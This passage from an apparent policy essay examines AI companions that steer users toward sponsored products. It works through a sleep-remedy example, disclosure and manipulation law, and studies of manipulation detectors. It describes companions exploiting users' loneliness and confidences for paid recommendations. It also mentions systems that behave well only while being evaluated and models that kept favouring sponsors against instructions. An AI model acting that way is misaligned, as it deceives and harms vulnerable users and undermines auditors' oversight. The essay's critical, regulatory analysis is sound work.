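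### A companion explains its recommendation

Suppose the companion scores possible suggestions from 0 to 10 for how well they suit the user, adds 3 points to anything a sponsor has paid for, and mentions the highest-scoring one if it scores at least 5. Seeing a doctor about her sleep scores 7. The sponsor's payment raises the herbal remedy's score from 5 to 8, so the companion recommends it. The companion also uses other stored information to decide when and how to bring it up.

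| What the companion used | How it knew | What would change without it |
|---|---|---|
| Her complaints about bad sleep | She said so | Neither suggestion would reach 5, so it would make none |
| Her money worries | She said so | It would not stress that the remedy costs less than a clinic |
| Her sister's name | She said so | It would not add that her sister worries about her |
| Her loneliness late at night | It inferred this from when she writes | It would raise the remedy at another time |
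| The manufacturer's payment | The operator's instructions | It would suggest seeing a doctor |

If the companion told her that it suggested the remedy because she sleeps badly, it would be telling the truth and naming an acceptable source. The explanation might also make her more likely to buy, as on the reward-scheme sites. But it would leave out the payment, which is the only reason she heard about the remedy instead of the doctor. An explanation of personalisation can therefore be accurate and still hide the persuasive goal.

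A full explanation would list all five rows. Going by Kim and colleagues' results, she would probably object more to the guess about her loneliness than to the use of her complaints about sleep. The use of her sister's name might bother her more than either, because the companion used someone she loves to make a sales pitch sound caring. This might be so even though the name had no effect on which product the companion chose.

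Telling users about personalisation during the conversation may also make a recommendation less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had an AI assistant argue against experts' advice on a flood-defence budget in an invented city. For some of the 407 participants, the assistant announced that it would explain matters using their background, such as their job or hobby, and then did so. When its tone was neutral, this made it less persuasive than giving the same arguments without tailoring. A warm tone prevented this drop, so a friendly companion might be able to disclose personalisation without becoming less persuasive. Decisions hardly differed between versions, and in each, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat. The tailored versions changed the explanations as well as announcing the tailoring, so the announcement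 may not have caused the drop in persuasiveness.

The explanation should come from the app's records, because a language model asked why it said something can give a plausible reason that had no effect on what it said. Wei and colleagues propose logging which personal data and instructions were active during a conversation. A companion's log would have to include the sponsor's instruction as well as the memories.

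Nobody has tested how much each disclosure would lower trust. Researchers could tell one group of users only about the payment, another only about the use of personal information, a third about both, and a fourth about neither. Comparing the group told about both with the group told only about the payment would measure how much further personalisation lowers trust. The difference might be small if users already assume the worst once they know about a sponsor, or large if they can forgive a companion for advertising to them but not for using what they confided to do it.

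Wei and colleagues also propose a switch that turns off adaptation while keeping the service available. With a similar switch for memory, the woman could turn off the companion's access to past chats, mention that she sleeps badly, and ask what to do. In this example the remedy would still score 8 and the doctor 7, so she would get the same recommendation. She could then infer that her history was not the reason the companion ranked the remedy first.

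## What disclosure rules require, and the case for restricting the design instead

An operator's log could reveal why the companion recommended the sleep remedy to the woman, but none of the main laws on AI companions requires the operator to show it to her. Most require operators to disclose that the companion is a machine. Consumer law usually also requires them to disclose that a recommendation is paid for. Hardly any rules require them to disclose what they have instructed the companion to persuade her of.

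### Telling users that it is a machine

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person (European Commission, *Article 50*). Providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to start marking AI-generated content (European Commission, 2026), but software reads those marks and users don't see them.

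A companion's operator can rarely skip disclosure by arguing that users obviously know they are talking to an AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit that exception to cases with almost no doubt, and rule it out where children, elderly people or other vulnerable users might have access. Under the guidelines, one notice before the first conversation is enough for most chatbots, but companions should give periodic reminders because users may become attached or dependent. The system should also say it is an AI whenever a user asks, so the characters who told Phillips they were human would probably break the rule. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

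Under California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, an operator must tell an adult that a companion is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must send reminders every three hours only to users it knows are minors. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires more disclosure to adults. The operator must tell them that the companion is artificial at the start of a conversation, though it need not do so more than once a day, and again every three hours if they keep talking.

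The two states also define companions differently, as Rijo explains. California's law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but excludes video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. New York's law covers a system only if it remembers past sessions, asks unprompted questions about feelings, and keeps up a dialogue on personal matters. An operator could perhaps avoid New York's law by making the companion wait for the user to bring up her feelings.

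California's older bot law, in force since 2019, forbids deceiving people about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable under that law, however hard the bot then sells. All these notices disclose that the user is talking to a bot, and in the British experiment that disclosure had no measurable effect on persuasion.

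### Telling users who paid

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats a hidden advertisement as a misleading omission, so a trader must make the commercial intent of a message clear if the context does not. The E-Commerce Directive also requires that people be able to identify the business on whose behalf an advertisement appears. Both directives apply to AI companions, although neither was written for them.

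In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, including by leaving it out. Under its endorsement guides, an endorser must clearly disclose a connection to the seller if people would not expect it and it could affect how much they trust the endorsement. Since 2023 the guides have covered endorsers who only appear to be individuals, so a fictional character can count. That year, FTC staff also wrote that people should know when a commercial relationship is steering an AI's answer. The guides and the staff's advice are not law, but they show how the agency interprets the law it enforces.

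Utah has the most specific rule. Since May 2025, a mental health chatbot there may advertise a product in conversation only if it clearly identifies the advertisement and discloses the sponsorship. The supplier also may not use what the user has typed to decide which product to advertise or how to present it, so a complaint about insomnia could not trigger a paid recommendation for a sleep remedy. But the law covers only chatbots that their suppliers present as helping with mental health, or that a reasonable person would believe can do so. It may not cover an ordinary companion, even one whose users talk mostly about their mental health.

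### Telling users about the aim and the data

The EU's rules on political advertising come closest to requiring intent disclosure. Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers messages on behalf of political actors and messages designed to influence a vote or legislation. If the companion promoted a candidate, the operator would have to label the message as political advertising, name the sponsor and the election, and say whether the message was targeted. The operator would also need the user's separate, explicit consent to target her with her personal data, and could not profile her using sensitive data such as her health or political opinions.

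An EU user would therefore learn more about a sponsored politician than about a sponsored sleep remedy, but the operator still would not have to reveal its instructions to the companion. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU when these rules took effect, so a demanding disclosure rule can act as a restriction.

Under the Commission's guidelines on Article 50, AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as making purchases, should disclose on whose behalf they act. If the companion ordered the remedy for the woman, it would have to tell a human shop assistant that it was acting for her, but it wouldn't clearly have to tell the woman that the manufacturer had paid for the suggestion.

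Data protection law covers the information a companion uses, but mostly through documents that users read separately, and it doesn't require an explanation alongside a recommendation. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an operator must state what it uses personal data for and give users a copy of it on request. Complaints about insomnia probably count as health data, for which the operator would normally need explicit consent. Users can also object to the use of their data for direct marketing. California's privacy law gives people similar but weaker rights against larger companies.

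The EU's Digital Services Act does require such an explanation beside advertisements on online platforms. But *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) points out that a stand-alone chatbot doesn't fit easily into a law about services that spread users' content to the public. The AI Act requires a notice when a system infers emotions, but only from biometric data such as a voice or face. A companion that guessed the woman was lonely from the timing of her messages would not have to give that notice.

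### The sleep remedy in the EU and in California

Suppose the woman with the sleep remedy is a lonely adult. The table shows what a fully compliant operator would tell her. California's column includes the federal rules that apply there.

| Information | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| The companion is an AI | Yes, probably with reminders | Only if a reasonable person would be misled |
| The recommendation is paid for | Yes | Yes |
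| Who paid | Yes | Usually clear from the brand and the notice |
| The instruction to mention the remedy whenever she mentions sleep | No | No |
| Which of her confidences the companion used | In a privacy notice or on request | In a privacy notice or on request, if the company is covered |

In both places, a notice at the time of sale, such as "Paid recommendation from the manufacturer", could be enough. She would know why she should be careful about the remedy, but not that the companion had asked about her sleep as part of the sales pitch.

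The operator in the opening case broke the rules in both places by disclosing the payment only in a settings menu, after the purchase. The breach might never be discovered. Goutbeek cites a Commission estimate that illegal commercial practices online cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year, and regulators see even less of private chats than of web shops. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) notes that SB 243 lets injured users sue. That right covers only the duties in SB 243 itself, so a Californian would need another law, such as the state's general rules on unfair competition, to sue over a hidden payment.

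### When manipulation itself is illegal

Article 5 of the AI Act bans some manipulation whether or not the operator discloses it. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* lists four conditions that must all hold for the main ban to apply. Somebody must sell, supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

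The companion clearly meets the first condition. It may meet the second, since the guidelines' examples include advertisements that exploit emotional dependency. The third is harder to establish, because a regulator would have to show that she would not have bought the remedy otherwise. The companion almost certainly fails the fourth, because a harmless remedy that costs her a little money does not cause significant harm. It might meet that condition if it pushed her into a loan she couldn't repay or talked her out of treatment for a serious illness.

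Authorities can fine companies up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking this ban. The European Commission argues that the ban should be interpreted narrowly because the penalties are so heavy. Much persuasion that exploits a relationship without seriously harming anyone therefore falls below the threshold. Goutbeek adds that buying a different brand is not in itself a harm, even if a company that can steer millions of such choices has worrying power.

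Goutbeek also argues that regulators would struggle to prove purposeful manipulation when a companion's behaviour comes from training. The guidelines interpret the ban more broadly, so that it covers a system that learns manipulative techniques without anybody intending it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also stresses this point. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken appropriate precautions. A court may still give more weight to the word "purposefully" than the Commission does. If the court follows the Commission, an operator could not defend a companion trained for engagement just by saying that nobody had told it to plead with users.

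A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but it does not list loneliness. A lonely pensioner might be covered because of her age, but a lonely 35-year-old with a steady job would probably have to rely on the first ban.

American law has no direct equivalent, though the FTC can also act against unfair practices that cause substantial injury which consumers can't reasonably avoid. In January 2025, three organisations asked the FTC to investigate Replika's operator for deceptive marketing and manipulative sales prompts, according to Mills. Their claims are only allegations, but the complaint shows that advocates already use consumer law to challenge a companion's design as well as its missing labels.

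### Software that warns the user

If operators don't have to reveal what a companion is trying to do, independent software could try to detect it. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested an animated dog that sat beside a chat and barked when a separate AI model detected a manipulative tactic. The 150 American participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use a tactic such as flattery, claiming human memories or favouring a brand in ten of its 28 replies.

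Each of five groups had 30 randomly assigned people. One group got no help. Two read about the tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example. The last two got live warnings, which one group could dismiss and the other had to answer in writing before continuing.

| Help received | Followed the manipulative recommendations |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% |
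| Live warnings they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warnings they had to answer | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warnings made a statistically significant difference, lowering compliance by 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 28). In one choice, half of the group without help picked a lower-rated, more expensive hotel, compared with 13% of the group with dismissable warnings. The 6-point gap between the dismissable warnings and a briefing could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the warnings work better.

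People became more resistant to manipulation but no better at spotting it. No kind of help significantly increased how often participants flagged manipulative replies, which was the study's main planned measure, and 80% of all participants flagged none. Those who saw warnings they could dismiss did not report noticing more manipulation afterwards either. They may have changed course because the dog interrupted them, or because they grew wary of the chatbot in general.

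General wariness has a cost if the dog barks at harmless advice. In the group with dismissable warnings, the detector raised an average of 4.07 alarms on replies that were meant to be neutral and missed 1.27 of the ten manipulative ones. The share of alarms that fell on replies meant to be neutral was therefore

$$\frac{4.07}{4.07 + (10 - 1.27)} \approx 32\%$$

Some of those replies may have been manipulative by accident, but two people who checked a sample each found a manipulative tactic in only 2% of it. A user who hears several false alarms every evening may soon mute the dog.

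The DISARM interface produced a larger effect, as described earlier, but it displayed the tactic and hidden aim that the manipulative chatbot wrote down before each reply, which an independent tool would not have. Smith and colleagues had first tried to detect tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. An AI classifier barely agreed with either researcher (0.01 to 0.11).

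The people who checked AI Watchdog's chats agreed much more closely (0.78 on whether a tactic was present). The tactics in those chats were fairly blatant, whereas Smith and colleagues deliberately made their chatbot subtle and used 17 categories instead of five. The contrast suggests that detectors will do worst on the manipulation that users are least likely to notice.

DISARM lowered people's belief in the chatbot's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations, but their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. People with the interface continued the conversation without resisting in 40.5% of their messages, and confronted the chatbot about its motives in fewer than 5%.

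By the end, after the researchers had revealed the chatbot's aim, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than before. Those who had used DISARM showed a larger drop in the belief that assistants have their users' best interests in mind. A tool that exposes one bad companion may make people somewhat warier of honest ones.

Both studies used short conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot. A detector has a more basic limitation in the case of the woman with the sleep remedy. It might flag that the companion speaks more warmly about the remedy than about doctors, but it can't detect from the chat whether someone paid for the praise. Somebody would have to inspect the operator's instructions to find that out.

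### The case for restricting the design

People who want to restrict the design argue that disclosure leaves the hardest work to the user, who is least able to do it. To protect herself, the woman has to see the notice, estimate how far the payment has biased the advice, and find a better adviser, perhaps late at night and while talking to a character she is fond of. The operator only has to delete a line of instructions. In experiments, much of the persuasive effect remained even when people saw clear notices. And if a developer has trained a companion to keep people talking, there may be no written instruction that could be disclosed.

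One proposal is a duty of loyalty, which would forbid an operator to put its own interests or a sponsor's ahead of the user's. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that companies holding intimate data should have duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later developed a duty of loyalty for privacy law. For the flight-booking assistants that Wu and colleagues tested, such a duty has a precise meaning. It would set the fixed preference for the sponsor ($\alpha$) and the weight on the company's gain ($\gamma$) to zero, which leaves

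$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w}\right)$$

The assistant could still recommend a sponsored flight, but only as often as the price justified. If both flights cost the same, it would choose each half the time. In the worked example, the sleep remedy would lose the 3 points the sponsor had bought, and the companion would suggest a doctor, which would outscore the remedy 7 to 5.

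In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's idea, arguing that directors who already answer to shareholders can't also be loyal to users if the business depends on selling access to those users. This is a good reason to doubt a vague duty that leaves the business model unchanged, but a weaker objection to a specific ban on letting payments change the advice users get.

A ban on paid influence within answers would separate advice from sponsorship. EU financial rules offer a precedent, since firms that call their investment advice independent may not keep commissions from the companies whose products they recommend. OpenAI already promises a similar separation for ChatGPT, and a law would make that promise enforceable. Goutbeek would prefer to keep all advertising out of AI products that people use for emotional support, but proposes the ban as a fallback. Goutbeek wants it soon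 because no major provider was selling such influence in April 2026, so few companies would fight it.

That opportunity may not last. Rijo reports that Taboola, an advertising company, opened its AI answer engine to outside chatbot developers in June 2026, joining the firms that already sell ads inside conversations. But the research firm EMARKETER expected more than 80% of American spending on AI advertising in 2026 to go to ads next to AI content rather than inside chats.

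Regulators could audit companions for paid influence. An auditor would read the companion's instructions and training targets, then run the same simulated conversations with and without the sponsor. If the companion mentioned the sponsor's product in 20% of conversations without the sponsorship and 25% with it, the auditor would need about 1,100 conversations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A computer could run that many in an afternoon, but a user sees only her own conversations.

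Simulations would miss some problems. Goutbeek notes that harmful behaviour may appear only after months of personal conversation, and the European Commission describes AI systems that learn to recognise an evaluation and behave well until it ends. Auditors would therefore also need samples of real logs, which contain the confidences that users want to protect. They should judge a model's behaviour as well as its instructions, because some models kept favouring the sponsor even after Wu and colleagues told them to serve only the customer.

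Goutbeek also proposes that an independent body publish safety ratings for companions, as Euro NCAP does for cars. Euro NCAP cannot punish manufacturers, but buyers pay attention to its ratings. When the Rover 100 got one star in 1997, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. Five-star cars later had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars, although this may be partly because cautious drivers choose safer cars. Rating companions would be harder because testers would first have to agree on what counts as harm.

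The last proposal is to ban techniques that exploit attachment. Removing sponsors would not stop a companion from making users feel guilty for leaving or selling them its own subscription. Goutbeek would prohibit companions from making users feel guilty when they say goodbye, claiming to love them, or claiming they can meet them in person. Goutbeek cites a randomised trial of 3,532 people in which a more relationship-oriented AI increased attachment. People assigned to use AI more often did not feel measurably better, but wanted to use it more.

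An early version of California's SB 243 would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and prompts for more engagement, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the law. According to Mills, a newer California bill, SB 300, included measures against manipulative engagement techniques and the fostering of emotional dependence when it cleared a committee in August 2026. It is not in the table above because it was still a bill at that point.

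### Health coaching, adult choice and the meaning of manipulation

A strict ban could outlaw persuasion that people want. A user may ask her companion to keep trying to talk her into going to bed by eleven. Goutbeek cites clinical trials in which therapy chatbots reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. Supporters of a duty of loyalty reply that it forbids serving somebody else's goals, not persuasion as such. The Commission's guidelines likewise treat a chatbot that encourages a healthy lifestyle as legitimate unless it exploits users' vulnerabilities in ways that can seriously harm them.

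Coaching is harder to judge when somebody else benefits too. Suppose a health insurer pays for a companion that urges a user to exercise, because healthier customers cost it less. The user and the insurer want the same thing until she injures her knee and the advice that is cheapest for the insurer is no longer the best for her. One workable test is whether she would still accept the coaching after reading the companion's instructions. If she agrees to those instructions beforehand and can change them, disclosure and loyalty to the user support each other. Even then, a ban on using guilt could stop the companion from saying it would be disappointed if she smoked, though she might have asked it to.

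A different objection is that adults should be free to choose a cheap companion with advertising, even a biased one. Character.AI's figures show what is at stake. Its $2.5 million in monthly advertising revenue comes to about 21 cents for each of its 12 million users. That sounds easy to replace, but few of them pay anything. Subscriptions brought in $2.8 million, which at the full price of $9.99 means about 280,000 subscribers. Charging those subscribers for the lost advertising would add

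$$\frac{\$2{,}500{,}000}{280{,}000} \approx \$8.93$$

a month each, nearly doubling the price. Goutbeek replies that AI therapy with real medical benefits should reach people through the health system, and that nobody is wronged by losing free access to emotional support that doesn't work. This overlooks people who simply enjoy the company and don't regard it as treatment. A ban on paid influence in answers is easier to defend here, because the operator could still sell labelled advertisements next to the chat. It would lose only the extra money that sponsors would pay for the companion's own voice.

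Another problem with Goutbeek's preference for subscriptions is that an app can profit from attachment without showing advertisements if it charges for extra messages, as BIMOBIMO does. Goutbeek reasons that, because each message costs the operator money, the operator's ideal subscriber gets a lot of value from little use.

Adults may also want fiction about behavior that would look manipulative in real life. Someone can choose a jealous, possessive character just as she might choose a novel about one. A regulator could allow these characters and ban only scenes tied to the company's commercial interests, such as a jealous scene that the system starts whenever a user tries to log off or runs out of free messages. This would be less intrusive and easier to enforce than a general ban on jealous characters.

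In the United States, restrictions also face a constitutional obstacle. Courts usually accept laws that make companies disclose uncontroversial facts about what they sell, but they examine limits on truthful advertising more closely. Courts have not settled how far free-speech protection extends to a chatbot's output. In an early ruling in a 2025 case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat that output as protected speech. A law that restricts paid influence or training for engagement may be easier to defend in court than one that bans specific sentences.

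Manipulation is hard to define, which is a problem for all these proposals. If two researchers who designed a manipulative chatbot agree only moderately on which tactics its replies use, a company can't easily know in advance what a regulator will punish. EU consumer law deals with a similar problem by combining a general ban on unfair practices with a list of specific ones that are always illegal. A list for AI companions could include paid influence in answers and pleas to stay when a user says goodbye, and lawmakers wouldn't first have to agree on a theory of manipulation. They would still need a general rule, because developers would look for techniques that aren't on the list. The hardest case would be a companion trained for engagement that has learned which memories keep a lonely user talking, because it may never say anything false, mention a product or ask her to stay.
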